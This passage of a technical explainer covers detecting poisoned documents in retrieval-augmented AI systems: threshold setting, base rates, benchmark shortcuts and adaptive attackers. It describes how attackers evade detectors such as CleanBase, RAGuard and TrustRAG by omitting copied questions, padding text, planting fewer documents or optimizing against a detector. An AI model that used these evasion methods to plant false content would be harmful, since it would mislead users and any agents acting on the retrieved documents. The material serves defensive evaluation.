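Both columns use the same thresholds, set for a false-positive rate of 1% on clean questions. Even at a rate of 20%, none of the six scores Dahal and Xiong tested caught more than 4 of the 96. A third score, the lowest retrieval score in the set, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five planted passages, so it ranked every poisoned set as more normal than every clean one. Reversing it would have given a perfect result, but they rejected this because it would have tuned the detector to the attack.

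These two scores are cruder than AV Filter or RAGSentinel, so the exact figures don't apply to those methods, but they have the same weakness. Clustering can work better when the attacker plants more passages. Dahal and Xiong's adaptation of TrustRAG reduced the number of responses that mentioned the attacker's answer from 96 to 32 with five planted passages, but the number stayed at 60 with one. A system could check for both tight groups and outliers, though it would also get the false alarms of both checks. If every retrieved passage is false, comparing them can't recover the truth, and the system needs outside evidence such as a signed policy.

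### What hiding costs the attacker

Jin and colleagues reply that avoiding detection has drawbacks for attackers. Planting fewer documents leaves more genuine ones in the prompt, and making the documents less alike can make them harder to retrieve. They tested this with two adaptive attackers who still planted five documents per question. One had no access to the retriever and asked GPT-4o-mini to reword the copied question in five very different ways. The other knew every detail of the system and optimized the documents to be close to the question but far from each other. The figures are averages over the six corpora.

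| | Rewording, no access | Optimization, full access |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before adapting, no defence | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Attack success after adapting, no defence | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Attack success after adapting, with CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| CleanBase's miss rate after adapting | 20.3% | 96.1% |

The reply holds up well against the attacker without access, whose success rate fell by more than half overall. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one could probably vary the texts more. CleanBase barely affected the attacker with full access, who succeeded 38.7% of the time without it and 37.3% with it. Having to adapt lowered that attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points, but an attack that succeeds more than a third of the time is still serious.

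An attacker can also evade CleanBase, which looks for groups of three, by planting only one or two documents per question. On FiQA, planting two documents instead of five lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29%. But PoisonedRAG's texts were designed to work in groups. CorruptRAG needs only one text per question, so newer attacks may lose little effectiveness with fewer documents.

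An attacker can change $250 to $520 in an existing document without adding a new one. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five signals, including contradictions between retrieved documents and distance from their average vector. According to the paper, none of the five covers edits that change a value and leave the rest of the wording alone.

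## Setting the threshold: false alarms against missed poison

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong about almost every document it flags. When Jin and colleagues ran CleanBase, the scan for groups of near-copies, on the Natural Questions corpus with PoisonedRAG's texts, it had a false-positive rate of 1.8% and a miss rate of 9.6%. The corpus held about 2.68 million harmless documents and 500 poisoned ones, which gives these numbers:

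| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents | 2,680,000 | 48,240 | 2,631,760 |
| Poisoned documents | 500 | 452 | 48 |

Only 452 of the 48,692 flagged documents (0.93%) are poisoned. The scan is still informative, because poison is about 50 times as common among the flagged documents as in the whole corpus. But a person checking the flags would read about 107 harmless documents for each poisoned one. At two minutes per document, checking them all would take more than 1,600 hours.

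If π is the prevalence, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = π(1 − *m*) ÷ (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on *f* than on *m*. Catching all 500 poisoned documents would raise that share only from 0.93% to 1.03%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 1.8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.017%, or one harmless document in 5,900.

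### The base-rate argument

Security researchers met this problem long before RAG. Axelsson described it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000, for programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% would be real.

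Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector more than its ability to recognize attacks does. Research on operators of power stations and factories suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before 98% of its warnings are false. Even 50% false warnings would probably be too many.

Axelsson's prevalence figure was an educated guess, and nobody has a better estimate for poisoned documents. Their prevalence also depends on the attacker. The Natural Questions test used 500 poisoned documents to target 100 questions, but an attacker interested in a single question might plant only five. If its error rates stayed the same, CleanBase would then raise more than 10,000 false alarms for each correct flag.

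Checks at retrieval face the same problem, although tests make it hard to see. Researchers usually test only questions that an attacker has targeted, so poison is common among the results. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, it made up about 2% of each corpus but between 9% and 75% of the retrieved documents. Suppose instead that a working system answers 10,000 questions a day, retrieving five chunks for each, and an attacker has poisoned all five chunks for ten of those questions. Then 50 of the 50,000 chunks are poisoned. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% would flag 45 poisoned chunks and about 500 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags would be correct.

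### When false alarms cost little

Jin and colleagues have CleanBase delete the 48,692 documents without anyone reading them, reasoning that other documents contain the same facts. On ordinary questions, the system found a relevant document 52.2% of the time both before and after the clean-up of Natural Questions. Across all six corpora, the average fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%.

This test could not have shown a large loss, though, because if CleanBase had deleted 1.8% of the needed documents at random, the 52.2% would have fallen by only about one percentage point. The questions about wrongly flagged documents, described earlier, showed a clearer drop.

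Choudhary and colleagues make a similar choice for the AV Filter, which removes passages that dominate an answer. On average, it removed at least one passage from 24% of clean retrievals. They accept this because losing a few genuine passages usually does less harm than keeping a poisoned one.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

There are four main ways to set a threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What it assumes |
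|---|---|---|
| Percentile | The score that only a chosen share of clean documents reach, such as 1% | New harmless documents resemble the clean sample |
| Deviation | Mean + *z* × standard deviation | The scores follow a known shape, usually a bell curve |
| Alert budget | The score of the document ranked *K*th, where *K* = budget share × number of documents | Poison ranks near the top, and there are at most *K* poisoned documents |
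| Cost | A probability of poison of 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* = cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false block | The score is an accurate probability, and the costs are known |

The percentile rule is the simplest. With 1,000 clean documents and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The company needs no examples of attacks to set it, but it doesn't learn how much poison will pass.

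CleanBase uses the deviation rule with *z* = 2.5. In a bell curve, only about 0.6% of values lie that far above the mean. Jin and colleagues support the bell-curve assumption with a plot showing that similarities between random harmless documents roughly follow one. But CleanBase applies the threshold to links between each document and its nearest neighbours, which are not random pairs. The rule also controls how many links survive, not how many documents end up in a suspicious group. With the same *z*, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% on a corpus of scientific abstracts to 4.0% on HotpotQA.

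Neither rule limits how much reviewers have to check. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which studies thresholds for language-model classifiers, gives the example of a phishing filter with a 1% false-positive rate that sends analysts 500 legitimate emails every day. An alert budget sets the workload in advance. Habler and colleagues use one for their hubness detector, which looks for documents that turn up in unusually many searches. With a budget of 0.1%, a million documents would produce 1,000 reviews.

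However, a budget produces the same number of flags whether or not anyone has attacked. On a clean corpus, all 1,000 flags would be false alarms. If an attacker planted 1,500 documents, at least 500 would pass. Harmless documents can also fill the budget, as the 15 general hubs did in the earlier test. Habler and colleagues therefore suggest also requiring a score of at least 10 before investigating a document, because none of the million ordinary passages they scanned scored higher.

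Some detectors use fixed thresholds. TrustRAG's clustering step has two, 0.88 and 0.25. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, its false-positive rate was 1.4% on medical documents and 66.5% on financial ones. *BiRD* (2026), a filter that compares document rankings, uses a threshold chosen by experiment. For real use, the paper suggests making poisoned documents with known attacks and tuning the threshold on them. This measures the miss rate, but only for attackers who keep using those attacks.

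### Putting a price on each error

The cost rule starts from the harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a document is poisoned, and count the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless document as 1. A miss then costs *r*. Letting the document through has an expected cost of *r* × *p*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is at least as cheap when

*r* × *p* ≥ 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

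Kumar and Sahaym take this rule from work by Elkan in 2001 and use four values of *r* as illustrations.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false block (*r*) | Block if the probability of poison is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |

The rule also makes the disagreement about CleanBase's false alarms more precise. A document that CleanBase flagged on Natural Questions has a 0.93% chance of being poisoned, so deleting all the flagged documents is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 107 times as much harm as a wrong deletion. That ratio is plausible for one of several Wikipedia passages on the same fact, since losing it does almost no harm, but less plausible for a company's only warranty document.

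### Sending uncertain cases to review

A system can also send a document to a person. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of three-way choice in 1970, and Kumar and Sahaym include it in their cost formula, although their main tests don't use it. Suppose a review costs *c*, measured in false blocks, and the reviewer always decides correctly. The cheapest choice is then:

- let the document through if *p* is below *c* ÷ *r*
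- send it to review if *p* is between *c* ÷ *r* and 1 − *c*
- block it if *p* is above 1 − *c*

With *r* = 20 and *c* = 0.1, the review range runs from 0.5% to 90%. CleanBase's flagged documents, at 0.93%, fall inside it. The table compares the total cost of the three choices.

| What happens to the 48,692 flagged documents | Cost, in false blocks |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | 452 × 20 = 9,040 |
| Delete them all | 48,240 × 1 = 48,240 |
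| Review them all | 48,692 × 0.1 = 4,869 |

Review costs the least here, even though more than 99% of the flags are false. But if a review costs half as much as a false block, the total cost rises to 24,346, and the company would do better to ignore the scan and keep every document. When a review costs more than *r* ÷ (1 + *r*), the review range disappears, and the company again chooses between blocking a document and letting it through.

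### A help page and an agent that pays refunds

The right value of *r* depends on what the system does with a document. Suppose the company in the refund example has a public help page that answers questions and an agent that pays refunds. On the help page, a wrong answer and a missing answer might each lead to one complaint. Then *r* is 1, and the page should use a document unless it is at least 50% likely to be poisoned.

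If the agent acts on a false limit, it might overpay 100 refunds by $200 each before anyone notices, a loss of $20,000. If the system wrongly blocks the real policy, staff might have to handle refunds by hand for a day, at a cost of $100. Here *r* is 200, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. A document with a 5% chance of being poisoned is acceptable for the help page but not for the agent.

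The company can use one detector for both, with a different threshold for each. Kumar and Sahaym choose the threshold based on the route a question takes through the system, not on anything in the document. Otherwise, an attacker could label a document to get it the more lenient threshold.

A very low threshold helps attackers who want the system to block genuine documents. A false block can also cause harm if the agent loses the policy and relies instead on an old customer email with a higher limit. The agent should stop and ask for help when a required document is missing, so that a false block causes only a delay.

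### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if scores match the actual rate of poisoning, so that about 5% of the documents with a score of 5% are poisoned. A detector trained on a balanced set will usually overestimate the risk in a corpus where poison is rare. Kumar and Sahaym's detector learned from results in which 34.3% of documents were poisoned. In that set, a score of 50% means that a document's features almost double the odds of poison. If only 0.1% of documents are poisoned, the same features raise the probability to just 0.2%.

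Adjusting the scores for prevalence should fix this, but in Kumar and Sahaym's tests it left the total cost of errors unchanged on two corpora and raised it by more than half on legal contracts.

The average accuracy of the scores can also hide the worst mistakes. Suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 documents a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, and ten of them are. The average is exactly right, but the detector has confidently missed all ten. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of injected instructions, proves that the standard measure of calibration error cannot limit this risk, because harmless documents dominate the average when attacks are rare. A company should therefore check the scores of known poisoned documents separately.

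The cost rule can still help when the scores are informative. Kumar and Sahaym tested it on poisoned passages padded to a normal length and hidden among legal contracts. Replacing a 50% threshold with a cost-based one lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% and the total cost by 38%, but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. In 12 of their 26 test conditions, however, the 50% threshold and two cost-based ones led to the same decision on every document. In some of these conditions, *r* was 1, and in the others nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1.

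### Why the actual rate differs from the target

A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless documents may flag 10% of them. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym published the intended and actual false-positive rates of three detectors on four corpora.

| Detector | Target | General | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
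| RAGuard | 10% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

These are Kumar and Sahaym's own versions of the detectors. The individual figures are rough because each corpus had only 400 retrieved documents, including the poisoned ones, but DRS is far from its target on every corpus.

A false-positive rate below the target can mean that the threshold for flagging documents is too strict and lets through poison that a looser one would catch. On the general corpus, the perplexity filter missed every poisoned document. Allowing a false-positive rate of 5% would have reduced the miss rate to 81%, which is still poor.

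One cause is that Kumar and Sahaym set the perplexity and RAGuard thresholds with no more than 200 clean documents per corpus. The 99th percentile of 200 scores is the second-highest, so a single odd document can move the threshold a long way. Even if the 200 documents were independent, the false-positive rate would fall between about 0.2% and 2.4% in nine out of ten samples. The real range is probably wider, because all the documents came from the results for 20 questions.

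Chance could explain the 0.3% for perplexity but probably not the 10.3% for DRS, which came from a larger sample. A change in content is a more likely cause of the DRS figure. Kumar and Sahaym set the DRS threshold on the results for 20 questions and tested it on the results for 40 others. DRS is sensitive to small shifts in the vectors, so a new subject may look like an attack.

Ordinary changes have the same effect in a working system. A threshold set using help pages may flag most of the invoices a company adds a month later. Tests can miss this if the harmless material stays the same throughout. Axelsson suspected this problem in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, where the attacks changed between training and testing but the normal network traffic probably did not. A company can set a separate threshold for each kind of document and watch how many it flags. If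 a detector with a target of 1% suddenly flags 10%, either the content has changed or someone is attacking.

### Poison in the clean sample

Some documents that a company believes are clean may be poisoned. Suppose the company takes 1,000 of them and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If five of the top ten are poisoned, only five harmless documents reach the threshold, and the false-positive rate is about 0.5% instead of 1%. If all ten are poisoned, the threshold is above the score of every harmless document in the sample, and new poison passes unless it scores at least as high as the lowest of those ten.

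Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* and find the same pattern in nine datasets. Contamination usually makes a detector too lenient. But poison that scores lower than harmless documents, as PoisonedRAG's fluent passages often did on perplexity, lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. By their formula, if 100 of the 1,000 documents are poisoned and all 100 score low, the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

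Deleting the most suspicious documents from the sample can also distort the threshold. If the company removes the ten highest scores from a clean sample, the new threshold is close to the old 20th-highest score, and the false-positive rate doubles to about 2%. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label a small number of the highest-scoring items, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. For documents, this requires reviewers who can recognize the poison, and they might miss a refund policy with one changed figure and leave it in the sample.

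### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adjusts the percentile rule for the size of the clean sample. For a new document and *n* clean ones, the system computes

*p*-value = (1 + number of clean documents that score at least as high) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The system flags the document if its *p*-value is at or below the target rate. This *p*-value is not the probability of poison used in the cost rule. If the new document is harmless and comes from the same source as the clean ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, apart from ties. The chance of a false alarm is then at most the target rate, whatever score the system uses.

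With 200 clean documents and a target of 1%, the system flags a document if at most one clean document scores as high, because the value is then no more than 2 ÷ 201, just under 1%. If two do, the value is 1.5% and the document passes. With *n* clean documents, the smallest possible value is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a system with 50 could never flag anything at a 1% target. A company would need more than 5,900 clean documents to use a target of 0.017%, at which half of CleanBase's flags would be correct.

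*ConformalGuard* applied this method to language models that screen emails for phishing. Other ways of setting the threshold missed a 1% target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and overshot it by 3 points with Claude. The conformal thresholds stayed within the target. However, the guarantee requires the test data to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The emails in this test met that condition, but a corpus whose content keeps changing does not.

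The guarantee is also an average over many possible clean samples, and one company's sample may be unlucky. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for this case. For a percentile threshold with target *q*, the false-positive rate is, with a confidence of 1 − δ, at most

*q* + √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2*n*))

With a target false-alarm rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound is 10.6% for 200 clean documents, 4.0% for 2,000 and 2.0% for 20,000. The bound is cautious, and the actual rate would usually be much closer to 1%, but a small sample cannot guarantee that.

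A company may care less about what share of all harmless documents it loses than about keeping the ones that answer the question. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) scores each retrieved passage and uses conformal prediction to set a cutoff that keeps relevant passages at a chosen rate. The cutoff protects useful evidence but is no defence against poison, since attackers write their passages to look relevant.

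None of these methods limits the miss rate. A detector that scored documents at random would meet a 1% false-positive target while missing 99% of the poisoned ones. Any guarantee about misses requires assumptions about the attacker's documents, such as those Quan and colleagues make for RAGSentinel.

Cheng and colleagues bound the chance that poison makes up at least half of the passages left after RAGuard's filtering, but their bound does not hold for the attack it is meant to cover. They assume that poison is no more common among the retrieved texts than in the whole corpus. In the Natural Questions test, that would mean an average of 0.003 poisoned texts among the 15 that RAGuard retrieves. But attackers write poisoned texts to be retrieved, and PoisonedRAG got nearly five into the top five, so the assumption is wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

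## Whether published detection results hold outside their benchmarks

Suppose a vendor offers the company in the refund example a filter that caught nearly every poisoned document in a published test. The result will carry over to the company's agent only if the filter relies on a feature that real attackers' documents share with the poisoned documents in the test, the threshold from the test suits the company's documents, and attackers don't change their documents to get past the filter.

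Kumar and Sahaym tested these conditions on four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each: general-knowledge passages, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. They used four kinds of attack: PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, injected instructions, and documents that make the model refuse to answer. They compared ten defences: seven published ones, including RAGuard, DRS, RAGDefender and TrustRAG's clustering step, and their own trained scorer at three thresholds. The system retrieved ten documents for each question, and every defence judged the same ten, so differences in retrieval could not favour any defence. Each combination of corpus and attack had 40 evaluation questions.

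### Give-aways in the test documents

A detector can do well in a test by picking up traces of how researchers made the poison. Kumar and Sahaym measure two such give-aways, and need no detector to do so:

- **Copied question:** the share of poisoned documents that contain the targeted question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
- **Normal length:** the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of clean documents.

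For PoisonedRAG, the measurements were as follows.

| Corpus | Poison with the copied question | Poison of normal length |
|---|---|---|
| General | 100% | 100% |
| Medical | 100% | 0% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% |

Most of the poisoned medical passages were 37 to 50 words long, shorter than the genuine abstracts. In the legal corpus, every clean chunk had exactly 150 words, so any other length stood out.

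To test how useful these traces are for detection, Kumar and Sahaym built two deliberately crude detectors. One only checks whether a document contains the question, and the other only counts words. On the medical corpus, the word counter caught every PoisonedRAG document with no false alarms. On the general corpus, the question check also caught every one, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. No published defence beat these results on either corpus. Neither detector would flag a page of ordinary length that gives the refund limit as $520.

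A near-perfect result on such documents is therefore no evidence that a detector can identify poisoned documents without the give-aways. It might be able to, but the only way to find out is to test it on poisoned documents that lack them.

### Removing the copied question

PoisonedRAG's released files contain only the false passages, and its program adds the question to the front of each passage before planting it. Kumar and Sahaym could therefore test the original passages with and without the question, changing nothing else. These are the results on the general corpus.

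| Defence | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate with the question | False-positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG's clustering | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 93.0% | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
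| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Question check alone | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer held up much better, but probably because it detected passage length rather than false content. The planted passages were still short for this corpus, and word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.86.

When the attacker left out the question, the system still retrieved 93% of the planted passages for their questions, down from 99%. The drop is larger when genuine passages compete more strongly. In a separate test, Kumar and Sahaym ranked the planted passages against the genuine results released with PoisonedRAG. There, leaving out the question reduced the average number of planted passages in the top five from 4.79 to 2.40.

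The attack on TriShieldRAG that omits the copied question, described earlier, also worked when Mohanty and colleagues tried it on the full HotpotQA corpus of 5.2 million passages. It succeeded 85% of the time against the defended system, up from 10% with the original documents and almost the same as the 86% against a system with no defence.

Document length can affect detection as much as the question does. On the medical corpus, removing the question raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's scorer by only 0.9 percentage points, while padding the documents to a normal length raised it by 98.3 points. On the financial corpus, removing the question raised the miss rate by 42.1 points and padding raised it by 1.4. A researcher who tried only one of these changes could easily and wrongly conclude that the scorer was robust.

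Padding can also mislead, because it changes more than the length. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical poison with genuine sentences, the perplexity filter missed 36% of it, but it missed none when they scrambled the word order of those sentences. The fluent sentences had lowered the average perplexity, so length itself did not cause the failure. An earlier draft of their paper had presented this failure as a main result, which they withdrew.

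### The survey of 21 evaluations

The same give-aways are common in published tests. Kumar and Sahaym checked the papers, code and data behind 21 evaluations of defences.

| Poisoned documents used | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained the targeted question word for word | 8 |
| Had an unusual length or repeated text instead | 5 |
| Had neither | 2 |
| Could not be determined from what was published | 6 |

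In the evaluation of D-SCAN, an attention-based detector, the poisoned documents had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones had exactly 100, so word count alone would have given an AUROC of 0.999. The TrustRAG paper says its main test leaves out the copied question, but the code its developers released adds it.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations in the survey gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, though two of those were borderline cases. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little, since a filter that removes every document misses no attacks. Only one evaluation reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three included a test without the copied question but reported only how often attacks succeeded, so readers could not tell how many genuine documents the defence removed.

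The published results for many of the 21 defences do not show how well the defences would detect poison without these traces, or how many harmless documents they would remove, though none of this proves that the defences fail.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Suppose a filter flags every document with a score of 0.50 or more. In the published test, harmless documents score between 0.01 and 0.10 and poisoned ones above 0.90. An attacker then writes longer poisoned documents, which score between 0.20 and 0.40. Every poisoned document still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch all the poisoned documents without flagging any harmless ones.

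If the attacker's documents instead score between 0.01 and 0.10, as harmless ones do, the scores no longer rank one group above the other. The AUROC falls to about 0.5, and no threshold can separate the two groups.

Both failures occurred when Kumar and Sahaym tested their own scorer on medical documents.

| Poisoned documents | AUROC | Miss rate at the original threshold | Miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
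|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Padded with scrambled sentences | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Padded, and without the copied question | 0.483 | 100% | 95.7% |

At its original threshold, the scorer let through nearly all the padded documents, even though its AUROC of 0.953 would look excellent in a paper's summary. With a new threshold, it could catch about two-thirds of them if the company accepted a 5% false-positive rate. At that same rate, it would miss 95.7% of the documents in the last row, about as many as random flagging would.

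Kumar and Sahaym also tried a fix that a company could apply itself: setting a new threshold using separate clean documents. When the padding was genuine prose, this lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. When the question was also removed, the miss rate fell by only about three percentage points.

The threshold failed because the scorer had learned to rate short documents as suspicious and therefore rated longer ones as safer. Without length as an input, its miss rate on the documents padded with scrambled sentences fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. A scorer built from decision trees used the same inputs, including length, and missed none of them. The failure was therefore partly specific to one model, but TrustRAG's clustering, which has fixed thresholds and no trained scorer, also missed 82.7% of these documents.

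The system retrieved only 18% of the documents in the last row for their questions, so the complete loss of ranking there is less serious than it looks. Kumar and Sahaym's test on the general corpus was more serious. They made poisoned passages that imitated genuine ones in style and length, and the system still retrieved 86% of them. The scorer missed 94.8%, with an AUROC of 0.518.

RAGuard's result without the copied question falls between these two failures. Its AUROC of 0.758 is better than guessing, but at a 5% false-positive rate it would still miss 79.6% of the poisoned documents, so a new threshold would not solve the problem.

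### Results that held up

The same paper contains the strongest evidence against dismissing all published results. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released TrustRAG and RAGDefender programs unchanged on PoisonedRAG's original passages, with five genuine and five planted passages for each question.

| Program | Poison removed with the question | Poison removed without it | Genuine passages removed without it |
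|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG's clustering | 99.6% | 98.0% | 12.2% |
| RAGDefender | 88.4% | 83.0% | 7.0% |

Both programs look for passages that resemble each other. PoisonedRAG's five passages do resemble each other, with or without the question, and this similarity is arguably a third sign of poisoning. It is absent when an attacker plants only one document.

TrustRAG did worse when it received only the five highest-ranked of these ten passages. Without the copied question, it removed 85% of the poisoned passages. With the copied question, it removed 99%, but all five passages were poisoned in 86 of 100 cases, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84 questions. Returning nothing keeps out the false answer, but it doesn't show that TrustRAG can tell genuine passages from planted ones.

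The complete TrustRAG system also did well in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which tested 13 attacks on Natural Questions. It cut the success rate of every attack to 6% or less, from as much as 99%. A perplexity filter and a filter for unusually long embedding vectors each changed the rate by at most four percentage points, and sometimes raised it. But according to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the benchmark used poisoned text containing the exact question, so it doesn't test whether TrustRAG would keep its advantage against poisoned text without the exact question.

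TrustRAG also lowered accuracy when there was no successful attack to stop. Phantom, one of the 13 attacks, failed completely even without a defence, and the system answered 99% of the questions correctly. With TrustRAG switched on, it answered 82% correctly. The drop is a rough measure of how much accuracy the defence itself removes.

Kumar and Sahaym's own evidence has several limits. Their corpora are small compared with the one to ten million documents typical of other tests in this field. They used one retriever, and they tested five of the seven published defences only as their own re-implementations. The original PoisonedRAG text was available for just one of the four corpora, so they generated poison from templates for the other three. The give-aways also predict poorly how an individual defence will react, with the prediction in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus,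 attack and defence.

Errors are also a concern. A conference rejected an earlier version of the paper, and a check of the code found faults, including a baseline trained on the test corpus with the correct labels. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew all of that version's numerical results and rewrote the program. A later draft contained the faulty DRS calibration described earlier, which they also corrected and disclosed.

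Chance cannot explain the rise in RAGuard's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%. Even if all the poisoned passages for a question passed or failed together, a miss rate based on 40 questions would have a standard error of at most about eight percentage points. The direction of the result also agrees with Mohanty and colleagues' test on much larger corpora. But differences of a few points between defences mean very little.

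Artificial test data can also make a detector look worse than it is. Wanger hid 256 bytes in each embedding vector by rotating the vector, then tried to detect the change with a One-Class SVM, a program that learns the region where normal vectors lie. On randomly generated vectors, its AUROC was about 0.52. On vectors from real text it was 0.92, because real vectors cluster together and a large rotation moves them out of the cluster. Small rotations were undetectable in both kinds of vectors.

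### Attackers who know the detector

All the changes so far were fixed in advance. Kumar and Sahaym also tested an automated, adaptive attacker on the general corpus. It had at most 500 attempts per document and learned only whether their scorer accepted a document. The scorer's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%, and 85% of the poisoned documents reached the prompt. Kumar and Sahaym therefore do not recommend their scorer as a defence.

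They then tested the other defences on the same documents. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16% to 90%, although much of that increase may come from the missing question, which had already raised it to 76% in the earlier test. RAGDefender's miss rate rose from 0% to 37%. TrustRAG's clustering missed only 7%, but it removed 49% of the genuine documents, up from 20%. Nobody had tuned the documents to these defences, so an adaptive attacker would do at least this well.

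Detectors of altered vectors have the same problem. Wanger tested the One-Class SVM and an Isolation Forest, which measures how easily random splits of the data separate a vector from the rest. The table compares random changes with changes of the same maximum size made by an attacker who had full access to the SVM.

| Detector | AUROC: random changes | AUROC: attacker who knew the SVM |
|---|---|---|
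| One-Class SVM | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Every altered vector looked more normal than every clean one. The changes were small, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 between the original and altered vectors. The attack also defeated the Isolation Forest, although the attacker had optimized only against the SVM.

The test was small, with 200 vectors of 128 numbers in each group. Wanger did not check whether the altered vectors could still carry hidden data, so the test shows that the detectors can be evaded but does not demonstrate a complete attack. Wanger concludes that such detectors may deter casual attackers but cannot guarantee that vectors are intact. VectorPin's full check would catch every altered vector in the test.

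### What a trustworthy report contains

Kumar and Sahaym propose six rules for reporting detection results. Under these rules, a paper should give:

- **The make-up of the poison.** This includes the share of documents with the copied question and how their lengths compare with clean ones. Researchers must measure the text as planted. PoisonedRAG's stored passages would score 0% for the copied question, but its planted ones score 100%.
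- **At least two control tests.** Each should remove one give-away, and the paper should include the tests that changed nothing. A test that pads documents should also try padding without meaningful content.
- **Both error rates at the threshold a user would deploy.** They belong next to the AUROC. If the scores are meant to be probabilities, the paper should also show how accurate they are at the actual prevalence.
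- **The number of different scores.** If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, as in some of the threshold tests described earlier, the test cannot show that one threshold is better than another.
- **Comparisons at the same false-positive rate.** Kumar and Sahaym don't count a miss rate of zero as detection if the false-positive rate is above 50%.
- **What happened to documents that evaded the detector.** An evasion counts only if the system still retrieves the document and the false claim is still in it.

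These rules do not explicitly require a test against an adaptive attacker, but the results above make one essential. The report should state what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had, and whether it targeted this detector or a different one.

Results are also less reliable when they come from few questions or few repeated runs. When Mohanty and colleagues ran a pilot with ten questions, the attack success rate varied by 15 percentage points between identical runs, so a defence could appear to prevent one attack in seven by chance. With 100 questions, the rate varied by at most 2.3 points.

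## What to do with a flagged document

When a check flags a document, the system can use it with a warning, lower its rank, hold it for review, block it, fetch it again from its source, or stop the action that depends on it. The best response depends partly on which check flagged it. A failed signature check suggests that someone changed or forged the document, but a high anomaly score may only mean that the document is unusual.

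### Matching the response to the finding

Wanger's VectorPin reports each kind of failure separately, but one result can have several causes. For example, an "unknown key" result can occur because an attacker signed an altered record with their own key, or because an honest colleague's new key has not yet reached every verifier.

| Finding | Possible harmless cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
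| Invalid signature | A program damaged the record | Block the document, fetch it again and investigate a possible attack |
| Unknown key | The verifier's list of keys is out of date | Hold the document and confirm the key with its owner |
| Text differs from the signed text | An employee updated it and nobody signed the new version | Use the last signed version, unless it has expired, and ask the owner to approve the change |
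| Vector differs from the signed vector | The store returned a compressed copy | Remove the chunk from search and recompute the vector |
| No signature | The publisher does not sign documents | Allow it as information, but not as authority for an action |
| High anomaly score | The document is unusual | Warn, lower its rank or review it, depending on the stakes |

When a record fails a check, Wanger recommends moving it out of search, logging a serious event, and restoring it only after ingesting it again from the source. This repairs damage inside the store. If an attacker changed the source, ingesting it again brings back the false text, so the company should compare the new copy with the last signed hash.

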